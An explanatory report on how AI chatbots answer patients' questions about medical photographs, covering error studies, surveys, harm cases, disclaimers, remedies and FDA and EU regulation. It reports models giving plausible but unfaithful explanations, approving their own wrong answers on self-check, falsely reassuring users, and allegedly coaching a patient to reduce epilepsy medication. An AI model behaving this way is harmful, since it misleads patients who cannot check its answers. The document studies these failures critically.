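In 2024 a team at the US National Institutes of Health examined GPT-4V's explanations of its answers to picture quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine. GPT-4V chose the right answer about as often as doctors did, but 35.5% of its right answers came with a flawed explanation. The most common flaw was a wrong description of the image, which accompanied 27.2% of the right answers.

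Those percentages describe GPT-4V, which is long out of date. The Aachen study found the same kind of fault in newer models, though its figures can't be compared directly with these. The RadLE team has announced a classification of errors for its 2026 models, which may show how much has changed.

An explanation that fits the diagnosis is weak evidence for it, because the model generates both as text and the explanation can be a plausible story for an answer that came from something else, such as the wording of the question. According to *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), earlier experiments on text-only models showed that written reasoning need not represent the process behind the answer. A right answer with a flawed explanation may do no harm the first time, but it suggests that the model was lucky or used a shortcut, so the model might get the next picture wrong.

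Explanations help users check answers about text more than answers about images. If a chatbot explains that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach and that warfarin slows clotting, the user can look up each statement. If it says that a skin mark has an irregular border, that irregular borders are a warning sign for melanoma, and that the user should therefore see a doctor, the user can look up the second statement and judge whether the third follows from it. The first statement, which describes the image, is the hardest to check, and GPT-4V also made errors most often when describing the image.

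Doctors are better able than patients to judge a model's explanations. Their expertise allows them to "distinguish persuasive but unsound reasoning from clinically valid explanations", according to a study quoted in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. A study in which doctors catch a model's mistakes is therefore poor evidence that patients would catch them.

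Some developers try to make explanations easier to check by tying them to places in the image. For *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), experts drew boxes on 12,000 medical images and linked each step of a written explanation to a box. Models trained on this material pointed to the relevant areas more accurately. A box would help a patient find the grey patch the model is describing, but it would not help them decide whether the patch is a tumour or a blood vessel.

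Explanations can still expose some errors. Besides contradictions like MedGemma's, a user may notice that the reply describes the left knee when the X-ray shows the right, or mentions a scar that isn't there. Such a mistake is a good reason to distrust the answer, but most wrong answers probably don't contain one that a layperson would recognise.

### Why a stable error survives being asked again

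The easiest check for a user is to ask the same question several times. This can reveal some errors because a model usually selects its words partly at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. If the replies give conflicting diagnoses, at most one can be right, so disagreement is a useful warning.

Agreement is much less informative. Suppose that a model calls a mark harmless with a probability of 90% each time somebody asks. It will give that reply five times in a row with a probability of

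0.9⁵ = 59%.

Repeating a question shows how likely the model is to give a particular answer, but not whether that answer is correct, for example whether a mark on the skin is harmless or a melanoma. If the model tends to give the wrong answer because the photograph lost detail or the question suggested a common disease, every new attempt has the same problem. This is probably why ChatGPT misread the same three kidney tablets in the same way in all six runs.

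Majority voting doesn't remove this kind of error either. A vote among five replies raises a model's chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly if that chance starts at 60% (to 68%), but lowers it if it starts at 40% (to 32%). Over many questions the gains and losses can cancel out, which is roughly what happened in the ultrasound study. Voting made no significant difference to three of the four models, though it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 48.9% to 55.3%. GPT-4o was wrong in more than half of the cases, yet its replies were nearly as repeatable as those of Gemini 3 Pro, which was right in about three quarters.

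*Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* uses the term "stable wrongness" for incorrect answers that a model repeats with confidence. In tests of seven small open models on yes-or-no questions, a measure based on the variation among repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A user who accepted only the most consistent answers would have had to discard about 96% of all answers to keep the error rate below 5%. The models' internal confidence was slightly higher on average with an unrelated image (90%) than with the right one (87%), and averaged 79% with no image.

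The researchers got better results by measuring how much the model's support for its answer changed when they removed, blackened or blurred the image. This separated right answers from wrong ones 74% of the time. But the method needs access to the model's internal probabilities and a set of marked answers to learn from, which a patient doesn't have.

Repetition seems to work better when there are more possible answers. It scored 74% to 79% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the five-option ultrasound cases. In two of the medium-sized models Byun and colleagues tested, agreement also scored higher on open questions than on yes-or-no questions, at 76% compared with 66% for InternVL3-8B and 64% compared with 55% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A model that is guessing is more likely to say "yes" five times than to name the same rare disease five times. Someone using this check should therefore ask "What is this?"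 in several new conversations instead of "Is this melanoma?"

Developers can also make a model more consistent without making it better at reading images. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, trained MedGemma-4B to give the same answer to reworded questions about chest X-rays. In one collection, the share of questions for which at least one rewording changed the answer fell from 43% to 4% after training. But among the questions the model answered consistently, the share that got the same answer without the X-ray rose from 45% to 82%. The test had only 98 questions, and some matches may have been coincidences, because a model that correctly reads "yes" from an X-ray may also guess "yes" without it. Coincidence alone doesn't easily explain such a large increase, though.

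### Asking the model to check its own answer

A user might instead ask, "Are you sure?" or paste the answer into a new conversation and ask whether it is correct. To check whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the model has to read the X-ray again, and it may misread it in the same way. Other kinds of answers are often easier to check than to find. For example, someone who couldn't solve an equation can still test a solution by putting the number back in.

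Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six open models answer five sets of medical picture questions, then judge in a new conversation whether their own answers were correct. On average, the models approved 71% of their wrong answers. When a model solved the problem again without seeing its first answer, it made the same error, or a compatible one, in 79% of the cases it had originally got wrong. Some of the questions had only two possible answers, which makes an identical error more likely.

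Repeated checking did not fix most of the errors either. The models revised their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the models judged them correct. The models corrected no more than 6% of the initially wrong answers.

A second model from another company is probably better at checking an answer than the model that gave it. In Jin and colleagues' test, all six models were more likely to approve a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. Different models can still make the same mistake, as when all seven services in the ClinEdge study missed the same hip fracture. The models in Jin and colleagues' test were also small, and larger commercial models may be better at checking themselves.

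Narrower questions gave somewhat better results. When a model's two attempts disagreed, the researchers identified the smallest visible difference between the two answers and asked the model to look only for that, without showing it either answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong approvals, but also 12% of the right ones. A user could try something similar by starting a new conversation and asking, without naming a disease, whether the border of the mark is even all the way round. They could then roughly check the reply against their own leg, but a patient with an X-ray would still need somebody who can read it.

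## How patients use picture questions, and what harm has been reported

A wrong answer harms a patient only if they act on it, for example by cancelling an appointment or taking the wrong tablet. Tests of models alone can't measure this harm, so the evidence comes from surveys, news reports and lawsuits. Most of these concern chatbots in general rather than questions about pictures.

### How many people ask, and how many send a picture

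Over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026). The paper that coined the term "mirage" wrongly gives 230 million as a daily figure, which is more than 40 million according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). OpenAI repeated the weekly figure in June in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), so it may not have made a new count. These totals include questions about insurance and healthy habits, and they don't separate pictures from typed text.

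In two surveys, about a third of American adults said they had used AI for health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% of 3,488 adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons in June 2026. A quarter of all adults used them to find the cause of symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. None of the eight reasons mentioned pictures.

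KFF came closer to asking about pictures. Of the people who had used AI for health, 41% had uploaded personal medical information "like test results or doctor's notes", or 13% of all adults. This is a poor estimate of how many people upload pictures for a chatbot to read, because some of them probably pasted in text or sent a typed report, and someone who photographed a rash may not have thought of it as medical information. Garg and colleagues asked specifically about reading medicine labels, but they asked only 86 people, all of them blind or low-vision.

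In June 2026, the consumer technology columnist Komando (2026), in *The 5-minute AI check that catches dangerous drug combos*, told readers to photograph the front and the ingredient panel of everything they take and ask a chatbot about interactions. She also told them to take the results to a pharmacist and not to change a dose on a chatbot's advice. It is not known how many readers follow both parts of this advice.

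### What people do after the answer

In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked a chatbot about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Young adults did so less often. Of all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had used it without following up, so about 42% of the young users followed up.

Many health questions don't need a doctor, so failing to follow up isn't necessarily a mistake. It is more useful to know whether AI advice made people miss a visit to a provider that they would otherwise have made. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a late 2025 survey in which Gallup and the nonprofit West Health asked recent users whether this had happened in the past 30 days. Fourteen percent said yes. Some of these visits may have been unnecessary, but the survey can't show how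 many.

Raynes and Maese estimate that this represents 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They report that 25% of adults have ever used AI for health information, and 14% of that group is 3.5% of all adults, or roughly nine million people. The question about missed visits had 2,407 respondents, according to West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*. That is about 44% of the full sample of about 5,500, so the survey probably used a broader definition of AI use for this question. It may, for example, have included people who had only read AI summaries in a web search.

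In the same survey, 22% of recent users said AI had helped them identify a health issue earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. But 11% said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. These are the users' own judgements, so the 11% leaves out people who did not recognise unsafe advice, who are the most likely to be harmed by it.

### The Korean survey on prescription drugs

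In November 2026 the Korea Consumer Agency published a survey of 500 adults. According to The Korea Daily's *AI prescription drugs* (2026), 110 of them (22.0%) had stopped or changed a prescription drug because of information from AI, without consulting a professional. Of those 110, 56 (50.9%) reported a worsening illness or an abnormal reaction.

The agency surveyed only people who had used AI for information about medicines in the past year and had then bought or taken a product, according to 김 (2026), in *"AI가 큰 병 아니래서 버텼는데"…병원 갔더니 중증 진단 '날벼락'*, an article produced jointly with the agency. The 22% therefore does not apply to everyone who asks a chatbot about health, since many others would have read the reply and done nothing.

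The Korea Daily called the side effects serious in its headline, but mild symptoms were the largest category. The article's percentages match whole numbers of people only if they are shares of the 110 who changed a drug. On that basis, about 30 people had mild symptoms such as heartburn, 21 learned that their treatment had been set back, and 16 needed further treatment or medication. These total 67, but only 56 people were affected, so some must have reported more than one problem. The 16 who needed further treatment are about 3% of the whole sample.

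The survey also had no comparison group. People sometimes stop a drug without asking a doctor because it makes them feel ill, and some respondents would have had the same problems without a chatbot. Neither article gives the wording of the questions, so it is unclear how firmly respondents blamed the AI. The articles also don't mention photographs, and a person who photographed a drug's box would be counted the same way as one who typed its name.

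An American survey has similar limits. SingleCare, a prescription discount company, surveyed 1,000 people and found that 49% of AI users said AI guidance had changed how they took a medication. Those changes could range from stopping a heart drug to taking a tablet with food, as the leaflet recommends.

### Cases that involved a photograph

In July 2026, the dermatologist Roman Bronfenbrener described a patient who had arrived with a printed report from Gemini (*As AI Adoption Grows, Dermatologists Navigate Patient Misinformation*, Dermatology Times, 2026). The patient had uploaded close-up photographs of a rash and described it as itchy. Gemini diagnosed eczema and recommended a steroid cream, but the patient had shingles, and Bronfenbrener prescribed an antiviral instead.

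He thought the mistake was partly due to the limited information. Shingles usually forms a band on one side of the body, which a close-up can fail to show. A close-up helps a model read the imprint on a tablet, but a rash also needs a photograph from further away. The word "itchy" may also have made the model more likely to answer eczema. Looking up eczema would only have confirmed that steroid cream is a normal treatment for it.

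The error seems to have done little lasting harm because the patient saw a doctor. Antiviral drugs for shingles work best when started within about three days of the rash appearing, so a patient who tried the cream for a week first could have lost much of the benefit. Bronfenbrener said he had not yet met a patient whom AI had kept from seeking care for a dangerous skin lesion, though he expected such cases.

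In the other case, Jennifer Bresnick missed one dose of citalopram before her pharmacist corrected ChatGPT's mistake. A professional caught the error in both cases, which is probably part of why the cases became known.

### Cases that arose from typed conversations

The most serious allegation involves text rather than pictures. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a family sued OpenAI over the death of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle, who had epilepsy and died of a seizure. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT coached her on reducing her epilepsy medication. By 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with the chatbot, and she told it that she saw it as a friend.

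If the allegations are true, the failure was in the advice and in the way it built up over a long relationship, so a better vision encoder would not have prevented it. The case is not evidence of how often models misread pictures, but it is relevant to people who send photographs, because a model that reads a medicine box correctly can still give the same dangerous advice.

*해열제 복용법 틀리고 추가 노출 권하고...생성형AI 위험제보 376건* (박, 2026) describes 376 Korean reports of risks from generative AI, collected in 2026. These also mix different kinds of harm, from sexual images to wrong instructions for a child's fever medicine. In the fever medicine case, the user asked for instructions, and there is no indication that a parent had photographed the bottle.

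### Why the rate of harm is unknown

Case reports and surveys don't show how often picture questions cause harm. Calculating that rate would require the number of people harmed and the number of questions asked. Case reports describe only a few of the people harmed, and surveys give only rough estimates of how many people use chatbots for any purpose.

The few published cases are compatible with very different rates of harm. If one in every million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a given week came to serious harm (an invented figure), the 230 million people asking would include 230 such cases a week, or about 12,000 a year. Most of these cases would probably never appear in a newspaper or medical journal, because neither the patients nor their doctors would connect a late diagnosis with a chat several months earlier. A rate a hundred times lower would still mean about 120 cases a year,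 enough to produce a steady supply of news stories.

Doctors also see an unrepresentative group of the patients who consult chatbots. Patients frightened by a chatbot are likely to make an appointment and mention the reason, while those it falsely reassures stay at home and may die or recover without anyone learning about the chat. Doctors' complaints will therefore tend to make false alarms look more common, relative to false reassurance, than they are.

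The companies have better data. OpenAI monitors health conversations for possible factual errors, and reported in June that the share of replies with at least one flagged issue had fallen by 71% in two months. It didn't give the share itself, which could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. Factual errors don't always cause harm, and automatic monitoring of text may miss a reply that accurately describes the wrong disease. Still, publishing the actual rate, with a separate figure for conversations that include pictures, would be a useful start.

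### Fewer warnings in the replies

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 to see whether they still remind users that a chatbot isn't a doctor. They sent each model 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs, submitting each picture three times with a question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They counted a reply as containing a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

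The table compares an older and a newer model from three companies.

| Model and year | Mammograms (% with disclaimer) | Chest X-rays (% with disclaimer) | Skin photographs (% with disclaimer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | 34.0 | 26.3 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok Beta, 2023 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 3.3 |
| Grok 3, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024 | 57.2 | 54.1 | 33.8 |
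| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | 26.9 | 68.8 | 26.0 |

Disclaimers also became rarer in replies from Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included one in 15% to 24% of its replies in 2024, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet included one in 3.1% of its replies about skin in 2025 and in none of its other replies.

Sharma and colleagues report that the average share of answers about pictures that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% can't be a simple average of their results. The four models from 2025 average about 10%, almost entirely because of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the other three average about 0.3%. Disclaimers therefore almost disappeared from three companies' models but remained fairly common in Google's.

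Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it is arguably more useful to a patient than a statement that the model is an AI. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted both, and found at least one of them in 99% of replies. GPT-4.5 could therefore have scored zero and still have told people to get a mammogram checked.

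Other studies of pictures found different rates of disclaimers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports that GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its replies about X-rays of children's hips, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 76.8% and Claude in 60.0%. Yet Sharma and colleagues found that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave none in its replies about mammograms. The wording of the questions and the version of the model could both have contributed to the difference.

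*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten newer systems on questions about low back pain. The systems included a disclaimer in 82.8% of replies to text questions but only 28% of replies to questions with images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert gave no disclaimers on the image questions. Each of those three results rests on only five replies, but the overall gap is too large to be chance alone. If the gap holds more widely, users get fewer warnings with answers about images, which are harder for them to check.

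More warnings might not change much. The Korea Daily notes that the major AI services recommend consulting a professional, but only 30% of the people in the Korean survey did so before buying a medicine. A warning under every reply also doesn't help patients tell which replies are wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that models added disclaimers more often to high-risk pictures, such as suspicious mammograms, than to low-risk ones. But a model that mistakes a cancer for normal tissue may treat the picture as low-risk and leave the warning out.

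### What each kind of error can lead to

False reassurance is the most dangerous error when a disease gets worse without treatment. 김 describes a man in his thirties who typed his symptoms, abdominal pain and diarrhoea, into an AI. It made them sound minor, so he bought the medicine it recommended and waited. He got worse, and a hospital eventually diagnosed a severe condition. An AI that misread a photograph of a melanoma could cause the same kind of delay. GPT-4.1 missed most of the severe skin cases when it had only photographs, although newer models may do better.

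A false alarm usually does less harm, because the frightened patient sees a doctor who can correct it. It still causes worry, takes up appointments other patients could use, and can lead to unnecessary scans or biopsies, which carry their own risks. 이데일리's *"챗GPT가 암이래요"…AI부터 찾는 환자들에 의사들 '진땀'* (2026), whose title begins with the Korean for "ChatGPT says it's cancer", summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which American doctors complain of spending their consultations correcting AI interpretations of test results.

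A wrong drug or dose can do harm within hours, before any professional is involved. A patient who mistakes one tablet for another may take a drug they don't need and miss one they do. The danger depends almost entirely on the drugs. Missing one dose of an antidepressant is seldom dangerous, but a tenfold overdose of a child's medicine can be. This is also the error users can most easily prevent, by checking the imprint or label and calling a pharmacist before taking the medicine.

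Asking a chatbot about a picture can delay care even when the answer is right. Someone may spend two days taking better photographs and asking several chatbots about a symptom that needed attention on the first day. A sudden loss of vision or a rapidly spreading skin infection needs urgent care, whatever the picture shows or the chatbot replies.

### People who can't easily see a doctor

Any assessment of these harms has to consider what people would have done without a chatbot. In KFF's poll, 19% of those who used AI for health said being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason. People in underserved rural areas of the United States send ChatGPT nearly 600,000 health messages a week, according to Axios' *40 million people turn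 to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

People without a doctor do benefit from chatbots, but they are not typical users. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults.

Models may now give high-quality advice in response to typed questions. In OpenAI's own test, physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than those written by other physicians with unlimited time and internet access. The test covered health conversations in general, and models tend to be weaker on pictures than on text, so the result probably doesn't fully apply to a photograph of a rash.

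The best evidence of a benefit from pictures comes from a randomised study of 2,345 Americans, led by a Google researcher. Participants looked at photographs from 127 real skin cases and imagined having the problem themselves, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). One group could use ordinary tools such as web search, and another saw predictions from a prototype AI app. The app made people better at naming the condition, but their decisions about what to do next improved only modestly, according to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026). Those decisions matter more to a patient than naming the condition. The app was a specialised tool, not a general chatbot, and participants faced no consequences for a wrong choice.

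Whether a chatbot does more good than harm can depend less on its error rate than on what its users would have done without it. In an invented example, ten people with melanoma each send a chatbot a photograph of the mole. It tells eight of them to see a doctor and wrongly reassures the other two, and all ten follow its advice. If nine would have seen a doctor anyway, the chatbot has reduced the number who go by one, but if only three would have, it has increased the number by five.

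If the chatbot also sends a fifth of the 990 people without melanoma to a doctor, that is 198 appointments. The gain in the second group also assumes that everyone who gets the advice can follow it, but someone who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't pay for an appointment may still be unable to pay for one.

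## Remedies: database lookup, declining to answer, retraining and regulation

Most remedies prevent errors in only one or two of the four steps involved in answering from a picture. Confirming that an upload worked doesn't stop the model from misreading a tablet, and a drug database can't help much if the model gives it the wrong imprint.

### What users can do

No published trial seems to have tested whether any check stops patients from acting on a chatbot's wrong answer about a picture. The evidence for the checks below is indirect and comes mostly from researchers who did the checking themselves.

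| Check | Errors it can reveal | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model copy out the imprint or label, then compare it with the object | A missing picture or misread text | It would have exposed all three of ChatGPT's misreadings of kidney medicines |
| Type the imprint instead of sending a photograph | Misread text | It corrected the same three answers |
| Look up the imprint in a drug database | The right imprint matched to the wrong drug | Plausible, but untested with patients |
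| Move the camera closer | Detail lost in shrinking | Enlarging parts of everyday photographs helped, but nobody tested medicines |
| Ask an open question in several new conversations | Guesses that vary | It worked moderately well for two models on ultrasound quizzes, but misses errors that repeat |
| Take the object or the original scan to a pharmacist or doctor | Errors at any step | Radiologists beat the models in most comparisons, but pharmacists can't identify every loose pill |

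It is probably best to ask for the transcription first, in a separate message that doesn't name the expected drug. A user could write, "Copy every letter and number on this tablet, and mark any you can't read." A model that has already named a drug may change the characters it reports to fit that name, though it is unknown how much the order of the questions matters.

DailyMed, the National Library of Medicine's collection of drug labels, is the official reference for American medicines. The labels usually give a tablet's colour, shape and imprint. The library also ran Pillbox, a site for identifying pills, but closed it in 2021. Commercial websites still offer searches by imprint, so a user can find a possible match there and check it against the manufacturer's label on DailyMed.

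Patients should take the tablet and its container to the pharmacist, as well as the chatbot's answer. A pharmacist who is told only "ibuprofen 800 mg" can check the advice about ibuprofen but not whether the tablet is ibuprofen. For a scan, patients should bring the hospital's original files, which contain every slice and often the scale, because a screenshot has neither.

People who can't see a medicine's label or have no doctor to show a scan to could try a second company's model, though it may make the same mistake as the first.

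### Checks the software can run

An app can use ordinary code to count the attached files and stop a request that has none, before a vision-language model can invent a description. The app has to recognise that "What does my X-ray show?" needs a file while "What is an X-ray?" doesn't, and it may sometimes get this wrong. Counting files also won't show whether a file is blank or belongs to somebody else.

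Rejecting unreadable photographs keeps them out of the next step, in which the model picks out features, but an app that does this will also reject some usable ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs are unreadable. If the app catches 78% of those (MedGemma's rate on photographs of the retina) and wrongly rejects 10% of the usable ones (an invented figure), it will reject 156 unreadable photographs and 80 usable ones. About a third of its rejections would be mistakes, and 44 unreadable photographs would still get through.

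Blind people would probably get these rejections more often than sighted people, because their photographs are more often blurred or badly framed. An app that tells them which way to move the camera would be more useful than one that only rejects the photograph.

Letting the model decline could in principle prevent errors at any step, but models often answer when they shouldn't, especially when a picture is damaged rather than missing. The rest of the software also has to pass on any refusal or warning, not just the diagnosis.

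### Connecting the model to a drug database

A database lookup mainly protects against errors in matching an imprint to a drug. If the model misreads the imprint and no product carries the misread code, the search finds nothing and the user learns that something is wrong. But if another product does carry that code, the database returns a real drug with a real label, which makes the mistake more convincing. A reference picture next to the result would give the user a chance to notice the mismatch.

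The tests so far don't show how much a database would improve a consumer chatbot. Heo and colleagues tested purpose-built software, and in the Thai label study both systems had reference information. A proper test would give the same chatbot the same photographs with and without the database, but nobody seems to have published one.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that software that warns health professionals about drug interactions should have up-to-date information, show its source prominently and link directly to a trusted one such as DailyMed. A link would help patients too, but only if the model had identified the right drug.

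When a model reads an X-ray or a photograph of a rash, a database of medical texts can improve its advice about a disease but can't show whether the patient has that disease.

### Training a model to use the picture

Training usually rewards a model for correct answers, and it can earn much of that reward by learning which answers tend to follow which questions. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, published in July 2026, describes a training method that adds a second reward for using the picture.

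For each training question, the researchers found a very similar picture with a different recorded answer. The model answered the question once with the original picture and once with the similar one. It earned 1 point if its answer to the original picture was right, and 0.5 points if its two answers differed, whether or not the first was right.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 5,778 of these pairs. They then tested it on 400 questions, 100 from each of four medical benchmarks.

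| Result | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the real picture | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Right with a blank picture | 43.5 | 51.0 |
| Right with no picture | 34.5 | 50.8 |
| Same answer when the picture was scrambled | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Wrong with the real picture, right with the scrambled one | 14.0 | 6.0 |

The researchers emphasise the first and last rows. Accuracy rose by 6.7 percentage points, but with so few questions the true gain could be from about 1 to 12.5 points. Cases in which the model was right only when the picture was scrambled fell by 8 points.

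In the other rows, accuracy rose by 7.5 points with a blank picture and by 16.3 points with none, so much of the improvement may not have come from reading pictures. The trained model was also more likely to keep its answer when the picture was scrambled, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. They report this as unfavourable and call the method useful but incomplete.

The increase in unchanged answers also explains part of the improvement in the last row. A model can be wrong with the real picture and right with the scrambled one only if it changes its answer. Before training, the model changed 48.2% of its answers, and 14.0 ÷ 48.2, or 29%, of those changes corrected an error. After training, it changed 30.2%, and 20% of those changes corrected an error. This is still an improvement, but proportionally smaller than the drop from 14% to 6%.

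The choice of training pictures may have weakened the method. The answer recorded for a similar picture could belong to a different question, so the right answer to the original question might not have changed. Some pairs had a similarity score of 1.00, the maximum, and may have been the same picture with two different questions. If so, the training rewarded the model for changing an answer that should have stayed the same.

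Three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training pairs. On the fourth, VQA-RAD, the share of questions that the model got right only with the scrambled picture fell by 14 points. The model's accuracy on that benchmark rose by 6 points, which could be due to chance.

The study also tested an existing version of the same model that had been trained on about 23,000 questions about medical pictures and rewarded only for correct answers. It scored 58.8% with the pictures and 54.8% without them, compared with 56.5% and 34.5% for the original model. The training mostly improved its ability to answer without the pictures.

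Medical training is not enough to show that a model reads images well. It seems to have helped Neuro-VL with brain scans, but LLaVA-Med-7B answered without using the X-rays it was given. A buyer could ask a vendor for the results of an image-swap test as well as an accuracy figure.

### US law on images and text

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, and many devices need the FDA's permission before a company can sell them. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

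- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads medical images for diagnosis fails the first condition, however well it explains its results. In its January 2026 guidance, which is not legally binding, the FDA interprets "medical image" broadly. The term covers CT scans and X-rays, as well as pictures taken for other reasons if the software analyses them for a medical purpose, so it would include a holiday photograph if an app examined a mole in it.

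The FDA gives examples of which software it regulates as a medical device. A program that lets a doctor enter several drug names and see their known interactions can be exempt. A program that lists possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image is a device, as is one that classifies a skin lesion as malignant or benign. Software that summarises a radiologist's written findings for the radiologist to review can go unregulated, but not if it also analyses the image to produce the findings.

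The distinction between text and images matters much less for software used by patients. The exemption covers only software for professionals, and the FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. This applies whether the advice is about a typed list of symptoms or an X-ray. But the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some kinds of lower-risk software. None of its examples of such software involves a photograph of a loose pill or a medicine box.

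The fourth condition concerns whether the reader can check the answer, and patients face a similar problem with chatbots. To meet it, the FDA recommends that software point out missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. This would help chatbot users too, but the condition is written for readers with medical training and enough time to review the reasoning.

### Whether the rules reach general chatbots

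Accounts of the FDA's authority over chatbots seem to conflict. The ACR, the professional body for US radiologists, reads the guidance as covering online AI services that interpret medical images for consumers. But the trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots "don't currently fall under the FDA's purview".

This is probably because a product's legal status depends on its intended use. A website that sells readings of X-rays clearly has a medical purpose, while the company behind a general chatbot can say its product is for many tasks and not for diagnosis. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. US regulators can also consider a company's advertising and other conduct, so such a statement doesn't settle a product's legal status.

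Developers' usage policies set similar limits. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Under Anthropic's policy of September 2025, businesses that offered medical guidance to consumers through Claude had to disclose that they used AI and have a qualified professional review the guidance. Both companies also warn in their developer documentation against relying on their models to read specialised scans.

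These rules put most of the responsibility on the people and businesses that use the models. They don't stop a chatbot from answering when someone uploads a mammogram, and few patients are likely to read developer documentation. A company that considers its model unsuitable for CT scans could warn users of this in the app whenever they upload one.

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI by September, but none that used generative AI, which writes free text or creates images. That same month, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported the clearance of a tool built on a related technology, a foundation model, which is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The tool marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, a defined task that a regulator can test.

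Software that drafts whole radiology reports is at an earlier stage. In November, Harrison.ai announced that its software had received a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority review, but it isn't permission to sell the product, and it doesn't show that the reports are accurate.

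The FDA is considering how to evaluate generative AI devices. In August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it stressed is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The law firm Covington & Burling summarises the paper's ideas in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA would judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

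Neither measure directly covers how easily a user could notice the error. One app might misread the strength on a medicine box, and another might miss a fracture on an X-ray. Both give information, and both errors could be serious, but only the first app's user can find the mistake by looking at the object. Regulators could reasonably demand stronger evidence for the second app.

Manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device even if it ran on another company's model, according to Covington. That suits vision-language models, because an app's image resizing, instructions and upload checks all affect its answers. Developers of the underlying models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about them. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring that relied on patients'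 complaints would miss many errors about pictures, because patients often can't tell that an answer is wrong.

The paper leaves open which generative functions count as devices, including whether general chatbots do. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on medical AI in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

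### The EU and the UK

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers a product also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states for it, including in instructions and advertising. The regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption that treats text and images differently. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally must be assessed by an independent body, and the requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

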